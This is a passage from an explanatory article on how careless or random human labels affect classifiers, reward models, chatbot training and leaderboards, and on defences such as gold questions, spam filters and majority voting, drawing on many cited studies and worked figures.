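The most accurate model therefore also has the highest expected agreement, but the differences between models shrink. With 40% wrong labels, a model that is 90% accurate agrees with 58% of the validation labels, and one that is 80% accurate agrees with 56%. On a validation set of about 3,750 reviews, chance alone can move either rate by a percentage point or more.

In the experiment, choosing the stopping point on noisy instead of clean validation labels lowered accuracy on film reviews by an average of 0.14 points when 20% of the labels were wrong, and by 1.7 points when 40% were wrong. A small clean validation set thus becomes more useful as the noise increases, even if every error is random.

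### When most labels on an item are wrong

The proof requires the right answer to be the most common label for each item or group of similar items. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls noise with this property class-preserving and proves that this is the weakest condition that guarantees the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. Random clicking meets this condition, but some other kinds of carelessness do not.

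Fixed-answer raters are one example. Suppose a share f of the labels come from people who always click "relevant" and the rest come from careful judges. The recorded probability of "relevant" is f + (1 − f)η(x), which is above one half whenever

η(x) > (½ − f)/(1 − f)

With f at 20%, the classifier accepts every item that careful judges would call relevant at least 37.5% of the time. With f at 50% or more, it accepts every item. More data from the same raters will only bring the classifier closer to this wrong boundary.

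The harm depends on how many items are near the boundary. A 1992 theorem by Gábor Lugosi, which Priebe and colleagues use, limits the damage when raters err at rates α and β on the two classes, both below one half. The error of the resulting classifier is at most that of the Bayes classifier multiplied by

1 + 2|α − β|/(1 − 2 max(α, β))

When 20% of answers are fixed, α is 0 and β is 0.2, so the error can rise by up to two-thirds. If every item has a clear answer, the Bayes classifier makes no errors, so there is no error to increase. On close calls, the error can rise by the full two-thirds.

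Overall error rates are a poor guide to whether careless raters will shift a classifier's decision boundary. Unlike raters who answer at random, raters who always give the most common answer shift the boundary, even though they can make fewer mistakes. Preference labels are less exposed to this problem. If a company randomises the order of two chatbot responses, a rater who always picks the one on the left is choosing at random with respect to quality.

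If the chance of an error varies between items but does not depend on the correct label, the formula ε + (1 − 2ε)η(x) still applies, with a different ε for each item. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* shows that the best classifier then stays the same. If a hurried rater gets easy ads right and guesses on hard ones, the guesses slow learning on the hard ads but do not bias the classifier toward the wrong answer.

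However, when most raters make the same mistake, such as rejecting relevant but specialist items like the model-railway product on eBay, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to make it too. Suppose 5% of items are like this, 80% of their labels are wrong, and every other label is right. Only 4% of all labels are wrong, but the classifier will be wrong on 5% of items however much data it gets. If instead every label had a 40% chance of being wrong, the classifier could get every item right with enough data.

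An item's majority label is wrong only if at least half its labels are wrong, so if 4% of all labels are wrong, the majority can be wrong on at most 8% of items. Im and Grigas (2023) prove a general version of this in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. If nothing is known about where the errors fall, a trained classifier's extra error can be proportional to the average noise rate, and no method that uses only the noisy labels can do better in the worst case. To improve on that worst case, engineers need some clean labels or strong assumptions, such as uniform noise.

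The pattern of errors matters more than the rater's intentions. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that malicious label noise can be statistically no harder to learn from than random noise, if some available classifier fits the clean labels perfectly. Such a guarantee can hold only if the adversary cannot concentrate errors on chosen items, because no learner could recover the correct labels for items that are mostly mislabeled. Careless raters who share a misunderstanding can also concentrate errors in this way.

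eBay's labels probably contain both independent and shared mistakes. More labels would help a classifier overcome the independent ones, but not those that most of the raters share.

### Random flips against human mistakes

Experiments on text support the distinction, though less consistently than the theory would suggest. The largest losses come from automatic labels. In addition to testing random flips, Zhu and colleagues trained BERT on Yorùbá and Hausa news headlines that a program had labelled by keyword. With half the Hausa labels wrong, accuracy was 47%, compared with 84% for clean labels. With a third of the Yorùbá labels wrong, it was 65%, compared with 74%.

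The program made the same mistake whenever the same keyword appeared, and for one Hausa topic the wrong labels outnumbered the right ones. BERT therefore learned the mistakes as part of the task. Zhu and colleagues checked this by comparing the loss on correct and wrong labels when training stopped. With 70% random errors in the news topics, a wrong label had a higher loss than a correct one in 96% of comparisons. In the Hausa data, the figure was only 65%. But the two African datasets had at most about 2,000 training headlines, so their small size may account for some of the damage.

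Early stopping on noisy labels also failed when the labels had keyword-style errors. Zhu (2025), in *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, tested several training methods on eight English datasets labeled automatically by rules. When he validated on similarly noisy labels, the trained models were barely more accurate than the rules themselves, and choosing the settings at random worked about as well. A validation set with the same systematic errors as the training data gives higher scores to models that copy those errors. About 30 clean labels per class were usually enough to correct the choice of settings.

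Human errors fall somewhere between the errors of keyword rules and random errors. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) compared human and random errors on 1,827 tweets in which experts had labelled each word's part of speech and crowd workers had later labelled the same words. They replaced up to 20% of the expert labels with either random labels or crowd workers' labels that disagreed with the experts. In one version they took individual dissenting labels, and in another they took all of one worker's dissenting labels before moving on to the next worker. They then trained a language model on each version.

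Accuracy on the experts' labels stayed high even at 20% noise when the errors were random, but it fell steadily with increasing noise when the errors were human. Some of the models still appeared to improve when the researchers tested them on labels with the same kind of human error, because they had learned to reproduce the crowd's mistakes. A company that tests its classifier on its own raters' labels could therefore miss the problem.

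Agro and Aldarmaki used the same method to add human errors to the tweets and to a much larger dataset, SNLI. In SNLI, raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Wrong labels added | Accuracy on tweets | Accuracy on sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| 30% | 73.0% | 82.0% |

On the tweets, BERT lost nearly one point of accuracy for every point of human error up to 20%. On the sentence pairs, it lost only three points at 30% error. Agro and Aldarmaki suggest that many of the pairs were ambiguous, so the labels counted as wrong were often defensible. The dissenting votes may also have been spread across similar pairs without forming a majority, and would then act much like random errors. Agro and Aldarmaki did not compare human errors with random flips, so Chong and colleagues'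 experiment is the better evidence that the type of error caused the loss on the tweets.

Models that learn to rank search results are also sensitive to errors in human relevance labels, even though the same errors have little effect on which of two existing search systems scores higher. Correcting labels that conflict with users' clicks can improve these models.

A newer test found a smaller difference between random and human errors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built a dataset of 3,224 chatbot answers to questions about a given text. Annotators marked whether each answer contained claims that the text did not support, a task closer to chatbot rating than tagging nouns is. Even after training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time. The researchers then made 15% of the training labels wrong and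 trained Mistral-7B, a language model much larger than BERT, to detect the unsupported claims.

The F1 score, which combines how many unsupported answers the model catches with how many of its warnings are right, was 0.663 with clean labels, 0.631 with random flips, and 0.638 and 0.632 with two kinds of human error. According to the paper's introduction, item-dependent noise hurts detection significantly and random noise does not, but all three kinds of noise lowered F1 by about the same amount.

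Accuracy, by contrast, was 72.7% with clean labels and 73.2% with random flips, but 69.8% and 68.4% with human errors. This would fit the theory, but random errors are unlikely to improve a model, so the half-point gain suggests that chance affected the scores. Chance may also explain part of the three-to-five-point gap between random and human errors.

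## What does the noise do to a reward model and to the chatbot trained with it?

Uniform noise doesn't change which yes-or-no classifier is best, because the right answer is still the most common one. A reward model also has to get the size of its scores right, because developers use the differences between scores to train the chatbot. Random errors shrink these differences even when there are far too few errors to reverse them. The usual test of a reward model barely detects this shrinkage, because it counts only how often the model gives the preferred response the higher score.

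### Shrinking margins

Suppose that careful raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so they prefer response A to response B with probability σ(m), where m is the true reward margin. If random errors then flip a share ε of the labels, A's share of the recorded votes is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m). A reward model that fits these votes learns a smaller margin, m′:

m′ = ln( [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)] / [1 − ε − (1 − 2ε)σ(m)] )

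With a true margin of 2, careful raters choose A 88% of the time. If 25% of the labels are flipped, A gets only 69% of the recorded votes, which corresponds to a margin of 0.80. However much better A is, it can't get more than 75% of the votes, so the learned margin can't exceed ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10.

| True margin | Learned with 10% wrong labels | With 25% | With 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
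| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.39 |
| Upper limit | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

The order is the same in every column, but large margins shrink proportionally more than small ones. Small margins are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε. A margin of 4 is four times a margin of 1 when the labels are clean, but only 2.2 times when a quarter of them are wrong. The reward model therefore distinguishes less sharply between a slightly worse response and a disastrous one.

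Real reward models can only approximate these figures, because they give each response a single score. Suppose A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2. With 25% wrong labels, the formula gives learned margins of 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 1.05 for A over C. But with one score per response, the third margin must equal the sum of the first two. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit is about 0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. So some margins can end up slightly above the limit, though the order is still correct.

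Smaller scores can slow the chatbot's training. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling that penalty, so the chatbot changes less. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that training can be slow even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. In their theorem, the minimum time needed for a given improvement scales inversely with the cube root of the variance of the rewards. Halving the scores cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises that minimum by about 60%.

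Engineers commonly rescale rewards before training the chatbot, which undoes any shrinkage that affects all margins equally. Rescaling doesn't restore the lost contrast between large and small margins, and it magnifies any other errors in the scores, such as a bias towards long responses.

### Fifty-six reward models

Wu measured the shrinkage in another part of *Aligning to Illusions*. Wu took the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models on each version. Some were based on DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 86 million parameters, and others on Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. Including repeated runs and two further conditions, Wu trained 56 reward models and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

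In Wu's experiments, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved DeBERTa's average margin, and swapping 32.6% halved Gemma's. DeBERTa's accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.9 points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% swapped, it fell by 17.4 points to the level of chance, so its accuracy without swaps was about 67%.

If a model fits its labels perfectly, its average margin should halve by the time 25% of the labels are swapped, because that many swaps halve small margins and shrink large ones even more. DeBERTa's result fits this. Gemma's average margin halves later than that, so its scores must have been too small without swaps or too large with them. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but the two models also differ in design, and Wu trained only three Gemma models per condition.

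The drop in accuracy understates how many rankings changed. When trained with 30% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 20.4% of the test pairs differently from the model trained without swaps. Since accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, about 12% of all pairs must have changed from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably have occurred between any two training runs, especially on close pairs.

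As the noise increased, the models became less confident, but confident mistakes did not become more common. The models were confident and correct on 39% of test pairs without swaps and on almost none with 50% swaps. The formula predicts this pattern for random flips.

The scores also came to depend more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 without swaps, 0.22 with 10% or 20% swaps, and 0.29 with 30%. The paper's main text compares the 0.16 with 0.39 at 50% swaps, but the 0.39 is a rank correlation. The comparable figure at 50% is 0.15. The rank correlation does show that a model trained on meaningless labels still tended to score longer responses higher. It can't have learned this from the labels, because after 50% random swaps longer responses win no more often than shorter ones, so the tendency probably came from the language model's earlier training.

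The swaps added to errors already in the dataset, which Wu estimates at 10–15% of labels. If that is right, 23–26% of the labels were wrong in total when DeBERTa's margin halved. If the original error rate was 25%, as estimated with the equal-error formula, the total was about 33%.

### Close calls and clear choices

In the two further conditions, Wu concentrated the errors on particular pairs, reversing the labels of either the 30% with the largest margins, where the choice is clearest, or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the closest pairs reduced the average margin to nearly zero in both types of model, while reversing the clearest pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa's rankings differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs when the closest pairs were reversed and on 23% when the clearest were.

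If this finding holds in general, hurried raters who make mistakes on close pairs do much more damage than raters who are equally likely to choose at random on every pair. Wu argues that this is because the reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. This is partly right, because under the Bradley-Terry loss, a correct label on a pair with margin m pushes the scores apart with a gradient of size 1 − σ(m), which is 0.45 for a margin of 0.2 and only 0.05 for a margin of 3.

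But a reversed label pushes the model in the wrong direction with a gradient of size σ(m), which is 0.55 for the close pair and 0.95 for the clear one. Reversing the clear pair also trains the model to treat an obviously bad response as good. Careful raters would have split 55 to 45 on the close pair, so many of them would have given the reversed label anyway. By this reasoning, Wu should have found the opposite.

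Evidence from the same dataset also makes the result surprising. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge 512 of its pairs twelve times each, and sorted the pairs by the difference between the two responses' reward scores. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 83% of the time on the 20% of pairs with the largest differences, but less than half the time, roughly chance, on the 20% with the smallest. Training only on pairs with large differences gave a better reward model and a better chatbot, despite using less data.

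If labels on the closest pairs are already nearly random, reversing them should do little harm, while reversing the labels in the 83% group should do a lot. Wu's result may depend on how Wu ranked the pairs, so it is too early to conclude that errors on close pairs do the most harm.

### Accuracy in other tests

Earlier work also found that accuracy is robust to random flips. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters as reward models on each of four preference datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. Scores for chat and safety on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, held up until about 40% of the labels were flipped.

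These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of it means an accuracy of 55%, five points above chance, and a model that had learned nothing would keep 71%. The 79% result came from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's data, where the smallest model kept 89%. Larger models are therefore not always more robust, contrary to Wu's suggestion.

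Shen and colleagues also saw margins shrink. As they flipped more labels, the probabilities that the models gave to the preferred response moved towards 50%. This happened soonest for Anthropic's data and for votes from Chatbot Arena, which may mean that those labels were already noisier. Flipping 30% of the labels in a dataset called UltraFeedback halved the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 18 to 9 points, because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

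Most such experiments flip labels, which fixes the corruption ratio. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead simulates random raters. Its training data, HelpSteer2, records preferences on a seven-step scale from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, with a tie in the middle. The researchers replaced a share of these labels with a random step, which favours the worse response three times in seven, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result.

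| Random share | Labels that favour the worse response* | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

*Assuming that the original labels were correct and none were ties.

Even with three-quarters of the labels random, the reward model ranked 72% of RewardBench pairs correctly. Accuracy fell most on difficult pairs, dropping from 73% to 55% on the benchmark's harder chat questions, compared with a drop from 94% to 87% on ordinary chat. Differences of a few points may be due to chance, because each result comes from a single training run. On reasoning questions, for example, the model did better with 75% random labels than with 50%.

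The researchers also moved labels up or down by one step at random. Even when they did this to every label, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, slightly higher than with the original labels. A one-step move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. So raters who misjudge how much better one response is than another do far less harm than raters who don't read the responses.

### Choosing the best of many responses

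The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot generates N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Shrinkage alone does no harm here because it doesn't change which response scores highest. Selection suffers only if the reward model puts responses in the wrong order. Noisy labels make this more common because they shrink the true differences between scores but not the accidental errors from training on limited data.

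A small loss of accuracy can mean a large loss in selection. Suppose that the true quality of responses and their reward scores both follow a bell curve, with correlation ρ between them. The reward model then ranks two random responses correctly with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

and the quality gain from best-of-N is ρ times the gain from perfect selection. A reward model with 75% accuracy gets 71% of the possible gain, one with 65% accuracy gets 45%, and one with 55% accuracy gets 16%. The drop from 75% to 65% thus costs more than a third of the gain.

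Wu tested this with 200 prompts from Anthropic's dataset. A Gemma chatbot wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest from the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64. Wu then scored the picks with the reward model trained without swapped labels. When that same model also picked the responses, the average score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and at 50% there was no gain over choosing at random.

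The corrupted models' own scores for the selected responses, however, kept rising as N grew, even at 50% swaps. The highest of several scores tends to rise as more are drawn, even if the scores are pure noise. If they follow a bell curve, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who looked only at the corrupted models' scores would still have thought that selection was working.

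The experiment probably exaggerates the contrast, because the judge was itself a reward model. At 0% swaps, the same model both picked the responses and judged them, so the 0.335 includes any mistakes it made in both steps. It was also trained on Anthropic's original labels, including their errors.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, used stronger selection and a separate judge. They ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and the two halves of Anthropic's dataset. An existing reward model labeled the training data and later judged the results. To imitate human raters, it chose the better response with probability σ(βd), where d is the difference in quality, so it erred more often on close calls. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. The researchers trained new reward models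 on 40,000 labels and used them to pick the best of 500 responses.

Quality fell as the error rate rose, at a speed that depended on the training method. Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models with ordinary classifiers, which look at one response at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. The Bradley-Terry models did better when less than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better above that. They argue that selection only requires scores in the right order, so a developer can replace the Bradley-Terry formula with a method that ranks responses more reliably. Bradley-Terry, the standard method, may therefore not be the best choice at the error rates estimated for real preference data.

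With even stronger selection, noise can make the chosen responses worse as N grows. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while real quality starts to fall. They trained small reward models on a much larger reward model's labels, either unchanged or with 25% made wrong, and used the small models to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses. When a developer searches through thousands of responses, the highest-scoring response has often been scored far too high by mistake.

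Averaging the scores of five reward models prevented this decline when the labels were clean, but not when 25% were wrong. More cautious ways of combining the five models did prevent it. Compared with using a single model, they improved the final result by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy.

### Training the chatbot itself

Best-of-N leaves the chatbot unchanged. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of training the chatbot on noisy preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. They trained T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and answer Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. A larger model provided the correct preferences and judged how often the trained chatbot's response beat the original chatbot's.

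Each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the trained chatbot's win rate against the untrained one by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20–30 points when it was above 40%. The trained chatbot still won more than half the time at 45% noise, but less than half the time at 50%, where the labels were random and training made the chatbot worse.

The acceleration fits the arithmetic of the previous section, where the amount of data needed rises ever more steeply as the noise approaches 50%. Because the dataset stayed the same size, the last few percentage points of noise did most of the damage. Five more points of wrong labels would matter little to a company that already has 20%, but a great deal to one that has 40%.

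Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise, including uniform flips and errors that were more common on close pairs. At the same overall rate, all three did similar harm. This doesn't support Wu's finding that errors on close pairs are much worse, though the comparison is weak evidence at high rates. If no pair has more than a 50% chance of a wrong label, an average of 40% requires at least four-fifths of the pairs to have some chance of one, so even fairly clear choices must include many errors.

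*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports less robustness than Shen and colleagues found. Chatbots trained with DPO or a related method, SimPO, quickly became worse at telling preferred responses from rejected ones as the researchers flipped more labels. The flips depended on features of the pair, including length, so a model could learn them as if they were real preferences, which it couldn't do if the flips were random.

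Studies therefore disagree about robustness partly because they measure different things. A reward model looks robust when the measure is how many pairs it ranks correctly, because random noise shrinks the gap between two responses' scores before it reverses their order. Choosing among hundreds or thousands of responses exposes errors that matter less when choosing between two. The studies also start with labels of different quality, and flipping 30% of the labels does more damage to data that already contains many errors than to clean data.

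A reward model's accuracy, even when measured on clean labels, only partly predicts how good the resulting chatbot will be. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models generally led to better results, but that models of similar accuracy could produce chatbots of quite different quality. Accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N better than those of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method of training a chatbot with a reward model. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also predicted best-of-N results well. For training, it also mattered whether the chatbot and the reward model came from the same base model.

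### Testing on noisy labels

Wrong labels in the test set make the damage harder to see, just as noisy validation labels make classifiers harder to tell apart. If random errors affect a share ε of the test labels, a reward model that ranks a share a of the pairs correctly has a measured accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)a. With 25% wrong labels, the measured difference between any two models is half the real one. A perfect reward model scores 75%, one that is right on 90% of the pairs scores 70%, and one that is right on 80% scores 65%.

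This may partly explain why the drop in Wu's experiment was small, because Wu's test labels came from the same dataset and presumably had similar errors. If 25% of them were wrong at random, the measured fall from about 67% to 63% with 30% swaps would correspond to a real fall from about 85% to 76%. The real fall would then be 9 points instead of the measured 4.5, and the fall with 10% swaps would be nearly 2 points instead of 0.9.

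The ceiling is also a check on estimates of noise. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. If those errors were random and equally common in the test set, even a perfect model would score only 61% on average. Wu's smaller model scored about 67%. Either the estimate is too high, or many of the errors follow a pattern that a reward model can learn. For example, if raters wrongly favour long responses, a model that does the same will match more of their labels.

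### Careless votes on a leaderboard

Developers also use human preferences to compare finished chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. The site then ranks the chatbots by a Bradley-Terry score. Zhao and colleagues took a public set of 55,000 of these votes on 64 chatbots, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random votes. They then checked the ranks of three chatbots.

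| Chatbot | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, one chatbot fell five places, another rose five, and the third did not move. Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many real visitors vote carelessly, so the 10% is an assumption. If the random votes were coin tosses, about 5% of all votes would be wrong.

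Random votes pull every chatbot's score towards the average without favouring any of them, so these changes in rank are probably due to chance. Llama-2-13b-chat even fell two places with 5% random votes before rising five with 10%. Each chatbot appears in about 1,700 votes on average. Ignoring ties, replacing a tenth of those votes with coin tosses typically shifts its win rate by about half a percentage point, which is enough to change its rank when many chatbots have nearly the same score.

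However, the original ranks were no more certain. With 1,700 votes, the sampling error in a win rate is about 1.2 points, more than twice the shift from the random votes, so another 55,000 careful votes could have moved these chatbots at least as far in the ranking. The live site's ranks are steadier because it has far more votes. Sun and colleagues cite more than 26,000 per chatbot, and at that number the same share of random votes would shift a win rate only about a quarter as much.

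Zhao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest developer who casts 10% of the votes for a chosen chatbot. Each of the three chatbots they tested this way rose at least four places. More voters would not remove this advantage if the dishonest share stayed at 10%.

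## Can careless raters be caught, outvoted or replaced?

A company that suspects its raters of carelessness can test them and drop those who fail, collect several labels per item and combine them, or replace the raters with a language model. Testing raters and combining labels work well against people who answer at random, but much less well against mistakes that many raters share. A language model can also add shared mistakes of its own.

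### How many gold questions are enough?

To test raters, companies mix gold questions, items with known answers, into the ordinary work and compare each rater's score with a pass mark. On a two-way choice, a coin-tosser gets half of them right on average, so a short test lets many through by luck. If careful raters are right 80% of the time, the test makes these mistakes:

| Gold questions | Pass mark | Coin-tossers who pass | Careful raters who fail |
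|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 26% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |
| 25 | 17 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 33 | 2% | 1% |

It takes about 25 test questions to reduce both the chance of passing a random rater and the chance of failing a careful one to 5%. Fewer are needed if the scale is longer or the questions are easier. On a four-grade relevance scale, someone who picks grades at random is right only a quarter of the time, so nine questions with a pass mark of five are enough. On a two-way choice, eleven are enough if the questions are so clear that careful raters get 95% of them right.

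Suppose that 40% of raters toss coins, the rest are right 80% of the time, and all label the same number of items. At first, 32% of the labels are wrong. After a 25-question test, coin-tossers make up about 4% of the remaining raters, but 21% of the labels are still wrong because careful raters make mistakes too. The test also often misses raters who are careless only part of the time. A rater who tosses a coin on every second item is right 65% of the time and passes nearly half the time.

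The mix of right answers among the gold questions also matters. Le and colleagues ran their product-search job five times with different gold questions. Workers had to get through 20 gold pairs before they earned anything, and then saw five more for every 20 ordinary pairs, with an explanation after each mistake. The share of "Not Matching" answers was about 83% in the ordinary work, but ranged from 8% to 84% across the five sets of gold questions.

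Workers noticed the pattern in the gold answers and adjusted their own answers to it. Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, when "Matching" and "Not Matching" were about equally common among the gold answers. When 84% of the gold answers were "Not Matching", majority votes were right 85% of the time, hardly better than answering "Not Matching" every time. A worker who always gave that answer would have scored 84% on those gold questions, but only 47% on the balanced ones.

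### Gold questions for chatbot responses

Preference raters are harder to test because careful people can prefer different responses. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a developer also can't judge a rater by the quality of the finished chatbot, because that result comes late and depends on every rater's labels.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold questions for this work need a nearly certain answer and should look like the ordinary pairs. They used a reward model to find suitable ones. A common survey check, which tells participants to pick a particular option, doesn't meet the second requirement because it is easy to recognise. In a paid experiment on Prolific, the gold questions revealed raters' behaviour better than such checks did.

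Liu and colleagues also studied how to pay raters. In their model, the company pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing the test, and the rater decides how much effort to put in. Unlike a general pay rise, the bonus gives raters a reason to be careful, because with the 25-question test above, a careful rater would earn it about 95% of the time and one who tossed a coin about 5%.

Adding gold questions brings diminishing returns because raters adapt their effort to the test. The error rate of an ordinary statistical test falls exponentially as questions are added, but in this model the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 to 100 questions cuts that loss by a little more than half.

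### Filters for spam

In *How Much Spam Can You Take?* (2011), Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff examined how well gold questions and majority votes work when many workers cheat. They first collected 850 relevance labels on a five-grade scale from 33 Mechanical Turk workers and compared each label with the majority's.

| Type of worker | Share of workers | Labels that matched the majority |
|---|---|---|
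| Proper | 55% | 75% |
| Sloppy | 6% | 45% |
| Random | 21% | 20% |
| Random on most items | 9% | 52% |
| Fixed-answer | 9% | 35% |

By this count, 39% of the workers were spammers. If all the workers had given the same number of labels, about 44% of the labels would have differed from the majority label. Many of those may have differed by only one grade, and the majority was sometimes wrong.

The researchers then simulated workers of these types, with five votes per item. Gold questions made up 30% of the work, and workers had to get half of them right. This pass mark separates careless workers from honest ones only roughly. With ten gold questions, a simulated worker who answers 60% of items at random would pass about a third of the time, and an honest worker of average ability would fail about one time in ten.

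Vuurens and colleagues proposed two other filters that need no gold questions. The first repeatedly removes the worker whose answers are furthest from the consensus, collects replacement votes and recalculates the consensus. It relies on honest workers' mistakes usually being off by one grade, whereas random workers' mistakes are often off by more. The second looks for repeating sequences of answers. With half the workers spamming, combining these filters with better ways of counting votes was 9% more accurate than using gold questions and a simple majority. It also needed fewer votes, except when more than about 80% of workers were spammers.

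On the real data, the two filters rejected 13 of the 33 workers. Labels from the rejected workers matched the consensus 31% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. Part of this gap is expected, because the filters remove people for disagreeing with the consensus. The simulation also assumed that every item has one right grade.

Filters do much worse when honest people hold different opinions. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) looked for datasets in which several people had judged each item and earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. Only two of the 22 candidates were usable. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and the checks had flagged 19 of the people. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers about their jobs, and the checks had flagged 40 of the workers.

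The researchers tried three standard filters, which score annotators by their agreement with others or by a statistical model of spamming, and removed the lowest scorers. Removing an annotator makes the classification more accurate only if that annotator is more likely than not to be a spammer. In the harmful-language data, two filters met this standard for the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators, and the third soon fell below it. In the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average label on each item moved away from the average among genuine annotators.

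Most of the real spammers had answer patterns like everyone else's. Those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so their answers were less random than those of genuine annotators. When Fleisig and colleagues simulated spammers, all three filters caught those who clicked at random, but most missed those who always gave the most common answer, because such spammers agree with others fairly often.

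This result comes from only two datasets, one of which asked purely for opinions. Disagreement is better evidence of carelessness when a question has a right answer, as many relevance questions do. For preference labels, the result suggests caution, because filtering by agreement may remove people with unusual tastes and keep those who always click the same button.

### Judging a rater by the whole record

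A filter can also use the content of the items. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used messages that users had marked as safe or unsafe. Half of the users were simulated bad raters. The researchers trained a classifier on part of the data and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the rest. In one version of the filter, they deleted only the individual labels that contradicted the classifier. In another, they also dropped every label from users whose answers contradicted it too often.

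| Behaviour of the bad raters | Error with no filter | Single labels deleted | Single labels and whole users deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random on 80% of items | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Always "safe" | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong on 80% of items | 31% | 19% | 12% |

With no bad raters, the error was 4%. Checking a user's whole record gave no further protection against random answers but halved the error caused by people who always clicked "safe". This is probably because a classifier trained with random answers still tends to favour the correct label, which makes wrong answers detectable, while constant "safe" answers bias it towards accepting them. The training sets had only about 200 messages, so the exact figures may not hold for large datasets.

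### What a majority vote buys

Voting can correct careless answers without identifying the people who gave them. If each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong when two or three of its labels are:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

With ε at 25%, this comes to 16%. More votes help, but slowly when single labels are poor:

| Single label wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong | Majority of nine wrong |
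|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

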